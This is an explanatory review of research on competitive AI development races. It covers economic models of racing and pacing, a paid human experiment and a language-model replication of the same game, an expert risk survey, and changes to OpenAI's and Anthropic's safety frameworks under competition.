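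Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer that lets a competitor release an AI agent first can see what goes wrong without bearing the losses itself. Waiting is more attractive when customers switch easily, because the developer can win them back later.

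### When more rivals make a race safer

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind the model of fixed resources, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a race between two players is the most dangerous.

In Polborn's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Polborn compares this with the fear of some Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. A player more careful than the others loses strength without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on the least careful player. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, at the level set by the player who values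 winning most.

If the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 1/(1 + A), where

A = N² × (1 + π/N) / [(N − 1) × α × π].

The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of players, the value of winning to the player who most wants to win relative to the loss from a catastrophe (π), and how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology (α). With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7% for two players, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. If α rises to 30, the risk for two players is 42%, even though the prize is worth only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe.

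More rivals reduce the risk here because a player in a crowded field gains less from becoming slightly stronger. The harm from crossing the limit hardly changes, since a catastrophe is just as fatal to a player with nine rivals as to a player with one. By contrast, Armstrong and his co-authors' model counts only the winner's safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

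Polborn's result also depends on every player facing the same limit. Ten players who stay just below it are as safe as one player at that level. If each player's technology could instead fail independently, ten players each running a 2.6% risk would face about a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 13% for two players each running a 6.7% risk. Players who knew this might choose differently, but the safety advantage of having more players could easily disappear. Total risk also matters in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), where more developers make each one race harder as long as the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on their number.

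AI probably falls between a shared limit and independent failures. Developers use similar training methods, so a dangerous flaw in one company's model may well appear in the others. But each company writes its own code, secures its own computers and decides when its models are ready, so every new developer adds another chance of a mistake.

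## When companies would slow down: models of a race over time

In most of those models, each company decides once, but real developers can watch each other, change speed and resume after a pause. Restraint is easier to sustain when companies can respond to each other, because each can slow down on condition that its rival does too. When Anthropic reviews its six-week delays in January, for instance, it can see how its rivals have responded.

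Economists who study such races measure danger with a hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 0.12 a year, the chance of a disaster is 11% within one year (1 − e^(−0.12)) and 45% within five. Hazard rates add up over time and across companies, so they are easier to work with than probabilities.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

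In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change speed at any moment. Safety research sets a threshold that neither company controls, which rises at a constant speed, g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while both companies' models are at or below the threshold. While the leader's model is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the leader's existing model stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

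A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, with time measured in years, and safety research advances at g = 0.4 times the speed of a racing company. If both companies race, each one's profit grows at 0.5 − 0.3, or 20% a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety research, each one's profit grows at 0.4 × 20%, or 8% a year. Racing adds 12 percentage points of growth, which is (1 − g)(α − β), but exposes both companies to the hazard. If the hazard rate above the threshold is constant, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when that rate is at least 0.12 a year.

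The table gives each company's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit. The discount rate is 0.3 a year, so $1 of profit a year from now counts as about 74 cents today. Each company is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.08) if both pace forever, and 1/(0.3 − 0.20 + hazard) if both race forever.

| Hazard rate (per year) | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 4.5 | Racing only |
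| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 4.5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, the companies race. A company that starts level and races can count on a payoff of at least 6.7 whatever its rival does, so neither would settle for 4.5. This hazard is low only by commercial standards, since it means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The companies accept it because a disaster costs them only their future profits.

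### Why companies might race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.20, both companies would be better off pacing, and they can do so because a company that speeds up gains almost no lead. The other immediately races too, and the first gets 3.3 from the race instead of 4.5 from pacing. But if each company expects the other to race regardless, both will race.

To see why, suppose a company is slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold, and faces a rival that will never slow down. If it drops from full speed to the speed of safety research, its capability grows by 0.6 less a year, which costs it 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points of profit growth. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids exceeds (1 − g)α, here 0.30 a year. When both companies slow down, each gets back 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 points, because its rival's slower progress takes less of its profit.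 This leaves the 12-point cost in the joint comparison.

The joint comparison therefore gives the lower of the model's two cutoffs: pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.12 or more. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 0.30. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria, and the companies face a version of the stag hunt. If the hazard rises as the leader moves further past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising hazard into a single effective rate and use the same cutoffs.

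Where the companies start also matters. Suppose they are level, the hazard is 0.20 and both have already passed the threshold. They could pause until safety research catches up, but they would lose growth and stay in danger while they waited. With the numbers in the table, pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 1.3 years. So two companies that would have paced from the start may refuse to stop once they have passed the threshold.

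Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the first cutoff falls from 0.12 to 0.06 and the second from 0.30 to 0.15, because companies that pace can grow almost as fast as companies that race.

But cooperation between companies isn't always safe. For some hazards between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the companies take turns, one racing past the threshold while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone to a disaster that pacing would avoid.

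### Hidden models and mistrust

All this assumes that each company can see how capable its rival's models are, but developers often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. In their setup, a model starts to earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival only when it is deployed.

A company that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race until its rival notices. If that lag is one year and g = 0.4, the company gains a lead of 0.6, which the rival can't win back because the leader is already at full speed. The rival can still punish the company by racing, but only after noticing the breach.

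Whether this destroys the arrangement depends on the hazard, and secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With the numbers in the table, companies can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 2.3 years if the hazard is 0.20, about nine months if it is 0.15, and three months if it is 0.13. Above 0.30, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is, because racing is too dangerous even for a company that nobody is watching.

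A developer could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator see its internal models and report on them. This would make its restraint easier to believe and give its rival less reason to race as a precaution.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model of two competing companies, in *Racing to Ruin*, separates what the companies can see from what they believe about each other. A company that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from further development, so the risk ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though rivalry can delay this. With one set of the paper's numbers, the companies stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they split the market evenly regardless of what they do, but they can continue until it reaches 0.8 if market share depends on being ahead.

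When news of a stop travels slowly, both companies may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each company's confidence that the other is not a reckless type that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever.

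When trust is moderate, more transparency can make companies less likely to stop. A company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. If detection is faster still, the problem goes away, because a company that stops first knows its rival will follow almost immediately. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than either very good monitoring or less monitoring, but only in part of the model's range.

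### Three companies approaching very powerful AI

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan assumes that every speed carries some risk, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can always find a safe speed. Gan asks how much of that risk comes from competition. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

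Three identical companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable, and they keep that share for the whole period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months, and more capable models speed up research, so progress accelerates.

The hazard comes from having a powerful model in use and from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at any given level of capability by about 64%. Going slower allows more of this research but also exposes the companies to each dangerous model for more months. In most of the cases Gan considers, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

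A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. If no catastrophe occurs, the companies that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A company that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning it.

In the main scenario, the companies race through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one of them delayed by a month, its own models would become less dangerous, which would raise its expected payoff by 2.75%. But it would lose 0.25% because its profits would arrive later and another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it doesn't slow down.

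If all three companies delayed by a month, each would gain about 8.25% from the lower risk and lose only 0.25%, because no company's chance of winning the prize would change. A rule that sets the same research share for every company would therefore slow them down a great deal. The rule that maximizes the companies' joint value lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

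### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Gan attributes the gap between 75% and 6% to two causes, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The externality arises because a company that speeds up puts its rivals' businesses at risk as well as its own, but counts only its own loss. The table shows the effect of removing each cause. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

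| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed, but the externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

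Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, which leaves 27 points, or 39% of the gap, for the contest to explain. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. With three companies, the externality triples the weight of whatever a company gains from speed. If a company gains only 0.25% a month from earlier profits, tripling that adds 0.5 percentage points. If it also gains 2.5% a month from better odds of winning, tripling the total of 2.75% adds 5.5 points. Neither cause alone makes the companies race nearly as fast as both together, so there is no single right way to divide the effect between them.

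The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause. The gap also shrinks, from 69 points to 21.

The last row of the table may be the most useful for policy, because few governments or companies would accept a delay of more than four years. Limiting the delay to one year loses most of the benefit, but the resulting 47% probability of catastrophe is still much lower than 75%.

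### One company's restraint, more rivals and open research

If one company unilaterally cuts its research share to 0.06% for the whole takeoff period, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three companies to 0.06% would lower the probability to 6%, so one company acting alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction.

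Most of the improvement comes from the restrained company itself. Gan assumes that each company accounts for a third of the hazard, so the probability would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted. Rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is smaller. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so the predicted reaction is one of the least dependable results. The prediction is also for a permanent cut in research, which makes it of little use for judging a six-week delay.

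The number of companies also matters. Two companies would devote 11% of their compute to capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four or five would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% probability. If each new company adds to the total hazard instead of sharing a fixed amount, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five in every case Gan tried.

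Gan's most surprising result is that open research can slow the companies to the same pace as a common rule. If every company immediately published all its findings about capability, they would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because a company that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself. It would no longer keep the whole benefit of its own speed while counting only a third of the hazard.

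In practice, companies are far less open than this. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and it can keep its best findings private. Chinese developers that publish the weights of finished models don't reveal all the research behind their next ones. The result also doesn't account for what foreign companies would do with the findings. Gan interprets a catastrophe as people losing control of an AI system with the wrong goals, which leaves out criminals or terrorists who might misuse published research.

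Improvements in safety research reduce risk less when companies are free to choose their speed. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. For the same reason, Gan predicts that the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

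This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research encourages pacing. The results differ because companies in their model can eliminate the danger by staying at the threshold, and faster safety research makes that option more profitable. In Gan's model, companies can only reduce the danger, so another month of delay achieves less when safety research has already reduced it. Which model is more realistic depends on whether there is a speed at which development is safe.

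### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's figures of 18 months and 75% are assumptions taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offered both as judgments, and nobody has measured either one. Gan also assumes the research share of 50%, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed for companies to choose that share.

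The contest's importance is therefore partly a product of the method. Gan assumes a fast and very dangerous race, finds the other motives too weak to explain it, and attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation shows that something strong must be pushing companies if they would knowingly race into a 75% risk. It can't establish that real companies would do so, or that the missing motive is a commercial prize. Executives who thought the risk was 2% would behave in much the same way.

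No strength of contest makes the companies in Gan's model choose 50% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because their other motives alone then push them past 50%. Some probabilities in that range are plausible. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so the probability at full speed should be higher, though perhaps not much higher.

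The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so going slower means more exposure to each dangerous model. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, so part of that range is outside what the model can fit. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest fixed, companies facing a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months race at the maximum of 95%.

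The model also fails to fit under either of two other assumptions. The first is that more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training new ones. The second involves the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap the risk each company may take in a month, perhaps at 1%. The group guesses that this would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%, and Gan uses that guess to work out how productive safety research is. A guess above about 49% would imply that safety research is too unproductive for the model to fit.

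Under a cap of 1% a month, three companies that each ran the maximum risk for 18 months would together face about a 42% chance of catastrophe. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), adds that a government can't safely promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay unless it knows that safety research will be productive enough. If it isn't, the government will have to break one of those promises.

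### What both models leave out

Neither model includes the public's losses from a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 to each company and pacing 4.5, so the two companies together gain about 4.2 times one company's current yearly profit by racing. With the same discount rate and ignoring benefits to customers, a public loss of 30 times that yearly profit would cancel the gain, and an AI disaster could easily cause a larger loss. Both companies prefer to race when the hazard is this low, so an agreement between them wouldn't help, and only someone acting for the public would want to stop them.

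Both models also assume that the companies know the hazard and agree about it. If one chief executive thinks the hazard is 0.02 a year and another thinks it is 0.40, the first will race even when the second offers to pace.

The model also assumes a fixed number of companies. If the leaders slowed down, a new developer could use the time to catch up, and investors might fund it. Foreign companies raise a similar problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their two players could represent the United States and China, but then the model leaves out the rivalry between companies within each country.

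The models also leave out companies' finances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost, so a company can pause for years without running out of cash. In Gan's, compute doubles every six months no matter how slowly the AI models improve. Under the common rule, compute would grow about 2,900-fold in 69 months. Yet the companies would be less than 1% of the way through the takeoff period after a year and would take about 64 months to get halfway. Customers would have no better AI model to switch to, but it is hard to see why they or investors would pay for that much compute while the AI models barely changed.

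## Experiments and surveys on racing behaviour

Theoretical models of an AI race usually assume that companies choose the most profitable strategy. Real people might instead copy a rival or take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this by paying people to play a simplified race.

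### How the game worked

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Software matched each player with an anonymous competitor, and each represented a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, the two players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

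In each round, players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end received a much larger prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this "setback" was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of a setback. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not.

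The table shows average earnings in points for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe player facing a Safe one | Safe player facing an Unsafe one | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe earns more whatever the other player does. At 60% and 90%, players who stick to one choice are in a stag hunt, because each does best by matching the other. But players could change their choice between rounds, and a single Unsafe round is enough to beat someone who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that one round creates only a 10% risk and raises average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

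### The predictions that failed

The researchers publicly registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also measured each player's general taste for risk with a choice of gambles before the race, and expected it to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

Both predictions were wrong. From the second round onwards, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their risk preferences did not predict their choices.

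The first result is surprising because the extra risk should have mattered a great deal. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players tend to adopt the strategies that earn the most. When that tendency was strong, nearly all simulated players chose Unsafe just below a 60% maximum, and almost none did at 90%. To match real players' behaviour, they had to weaken the tendency and add more randomness.

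The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people take more risks when the danger is small. But 69% of the players in this group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as risk. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

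### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, the researchers used a regression to look for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. A regression estimates how each factor is related to a choice while holding the others fixed.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the regression, the coefficient on a rival's previous Unsafe choice was 0.607 (p = 0.002, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear by chance 0.2% of the time if none existed). For a player who had just chosen Safe and otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival's previous Unsafe choice raised that chance to about 65%.

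Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks. The coefficient on a player's lead was −0.296 per step (p = 0.048), so being one step behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The paper takes its title from this finding, but the result is fragile and applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. When the researchers left out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113).

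The pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. The relevant coefficients sum to about +0.17 per step of lead if the rival chose Safe and +0.21 if both chose Unsafe, so the player who was ahead was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These situations were common because players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that falling behind generally makes people reckless.

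Exploratory findings like these carry less weight than registered predictions because researchers who test enough combinations will usually find a significant result by chance. If they test 20 unrelated factors that have no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The result about falling behind could easily be such a fluke. The copying result is harder to dismiss because it appeared in every version of the main regression that included copying. However, it was weaker (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking.

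The data also cannot prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depended on what had happened earlier in the race. A new experiment could test copying directly by pairing people with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random.

### Would executives behave the same way?

The players had little to lose. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5, while a serious accident could cost a founder billions of dollars. People may gamble more freely with £2 than with a company they have spent years building. But executives competing for a much bigger prize might take risks that the players would have refused.

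The game also left out externalities, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Some executives would be more careful if other people's lives were at stake, while others might ignore harm that fell on someone else. The experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

The rule that losers face no setback could explain some of the risk-taking by players who were behind. A player who expects to lose earns more in each round by choosing Unsafe and faces no penalty for it. An AI developer in second place has no such protection, because its model can cause an accident even if a rival's model is better.

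Players couldn't talk to each other or make agreements, and no regulator could inspect or punish them. This probably made players more reckless. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), a review of earlier experiments, David Sally found that people cooperated more when they could talk first. AI executives can at least make public offers to slow down, as Dario Amodei has done.

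Finally, each player decided alone, with two minutes for each choice. A decision to release a frontier model normally involves safety staff, lawyers and senior managers, and sometimes the board. They might stop a chief executive from copying a rival on impulse, or they might all fear falling behind too. The experiment makes it more plausible that companies copy each other's risky behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so.

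### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI models play the same two-player game, each against copies of itself. Most were small, cheap models, though Claude Opus 5 was close to the frontier. The table compares their choices in the first five rounds with those of the human players. The last column gives the factor that best predicted a player's next choice, though it may not have caused that choice.

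| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who was ahead, and by how much |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clear |
| People | 56% | Rival's previous choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's previous choice |
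| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did but, unlike them, didn't tend to copy a rival. People also varied much more than any single model. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, human players showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 race fit one of two patterns.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also mostly chose Safe at 60%. As the table of earnings shows, this is the most profitable way to play if both players always make the same choice. But a model that plays against its own copy has a much more predictable rival than any AI company does.

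The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Some prompts described the company's executive as cautious and others as risk-seeking. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's caution in this game is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with a different prompt.

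A model can also give a valid answer without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly in 17% of tests. Showing it the arithmetic for the current round raised its rate of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. The larger models may understand the game better, but the researchers did not run this test on them.

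Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. These results can't settle the theoretical dispute about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

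The study is even weaker evidence about executives than the human experiment is. It would be more relevant if developers let AI agents decide how much testing to do, since the same agent might be careful or reckless depending on how someone described its job.

### How experts rate racing among AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The risks included "competitive dynamics", defined as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

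Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that racing would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The 16.6% therefore includes purely financial disasters as well as mass deaths.

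Experts rated only the risks they said they knew well, and just 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others. When the whole panel could choose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The panel also gave high estimates in general, putting the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with a proven record.

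Only nine panel members worked at frontier AI companies, so the survey shows what outside specialists think of racing rather than how executives see it. The survey is also not fully independent of the two game studies, because The Anh Han co-wrote all three papers.

The experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures by companies and governments would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to about 7%. They expected a smaller proportional fall for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%. The survey didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined voluntary promises by developers while another imagined a treaty.

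## What competition has done to safety testing and safety commitments

Under competition, frontier developers have rewritten their policies and published some safety reports late, and their staff have described hurried tests. Much of the public record concerns safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards a model's capabilities require before training or release continues.

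### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

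This promise would have given OpenAI, and any rival that believed it, less reason to hurry. In the terms of Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the promise lowers enmity, because OpenAI would treat a careful rival's success as almost as good as its own. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed both the promise and the cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025.

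The promise always left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed soon. The company would then have to negotiate the terms. It has not announced that any rival met the conditions.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI that don't include the Charter's promise to step aside. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) went further than Altman's document by concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact. He also wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This asks less of OpenAI than the Charter does, because the company would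 remain a competitor.

Altman promised to explain when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the Charter's commitment to step aside and help a rival that was closer to AGI. Competition is an obvious possible reason, because a company that needs tens of billions of dollars from investors can hardly tell them that it might abandon its main project to help Anthropic. But OpenAI's picture of AGI has also changed. The Charter assumed that one project would reach AGI first, whereas Altman now describes a series of capability levels that society adjusts to one at a time, which would leave no clear point at which to step aside.

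OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This is weak evidence that OpenAI does less safety work, since the restructuring came with a legally enforceable agreement that lets a committee of the OpenAI Foundation halt a release.

### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

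The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

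To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year. If OpenAI loosened the safeguards on an equally capable model, the chance might rise only to 2.1%, because criminals could already use the rival's. OpenAI could call the extra 0.1 percentage points insignificant. But a third developer could then make the same argument, and the rival would be under less pressure to fix or withdraw its model. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how much OpenAI can loosen its safeguards, but it doesn't stop standards from falling across the industry.

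Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it says little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs. A company that can decide for itself how much assurance is enough may not need an exception for rivals.

The same update removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune described this as replacing mandatory testing for the risk that models could spread disinformation with voluntary consideration of that risk. OpenAI said it would track only risks that met five criteria, including being measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable". It said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigns. These stated reasons do not involve competitors, and persuasion does differ from a bioweapon in how quickly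 it could do harm.

Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticizes the loss of a category for dangers nobody had yet identified. It argues that the old category covered such dangers in advance, whereas OpenAI would now revise the framework only once they became known.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the company's framework a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised from the start to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

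Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a future problem rather than responding to a failed pause.

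Anthropic also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic added that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

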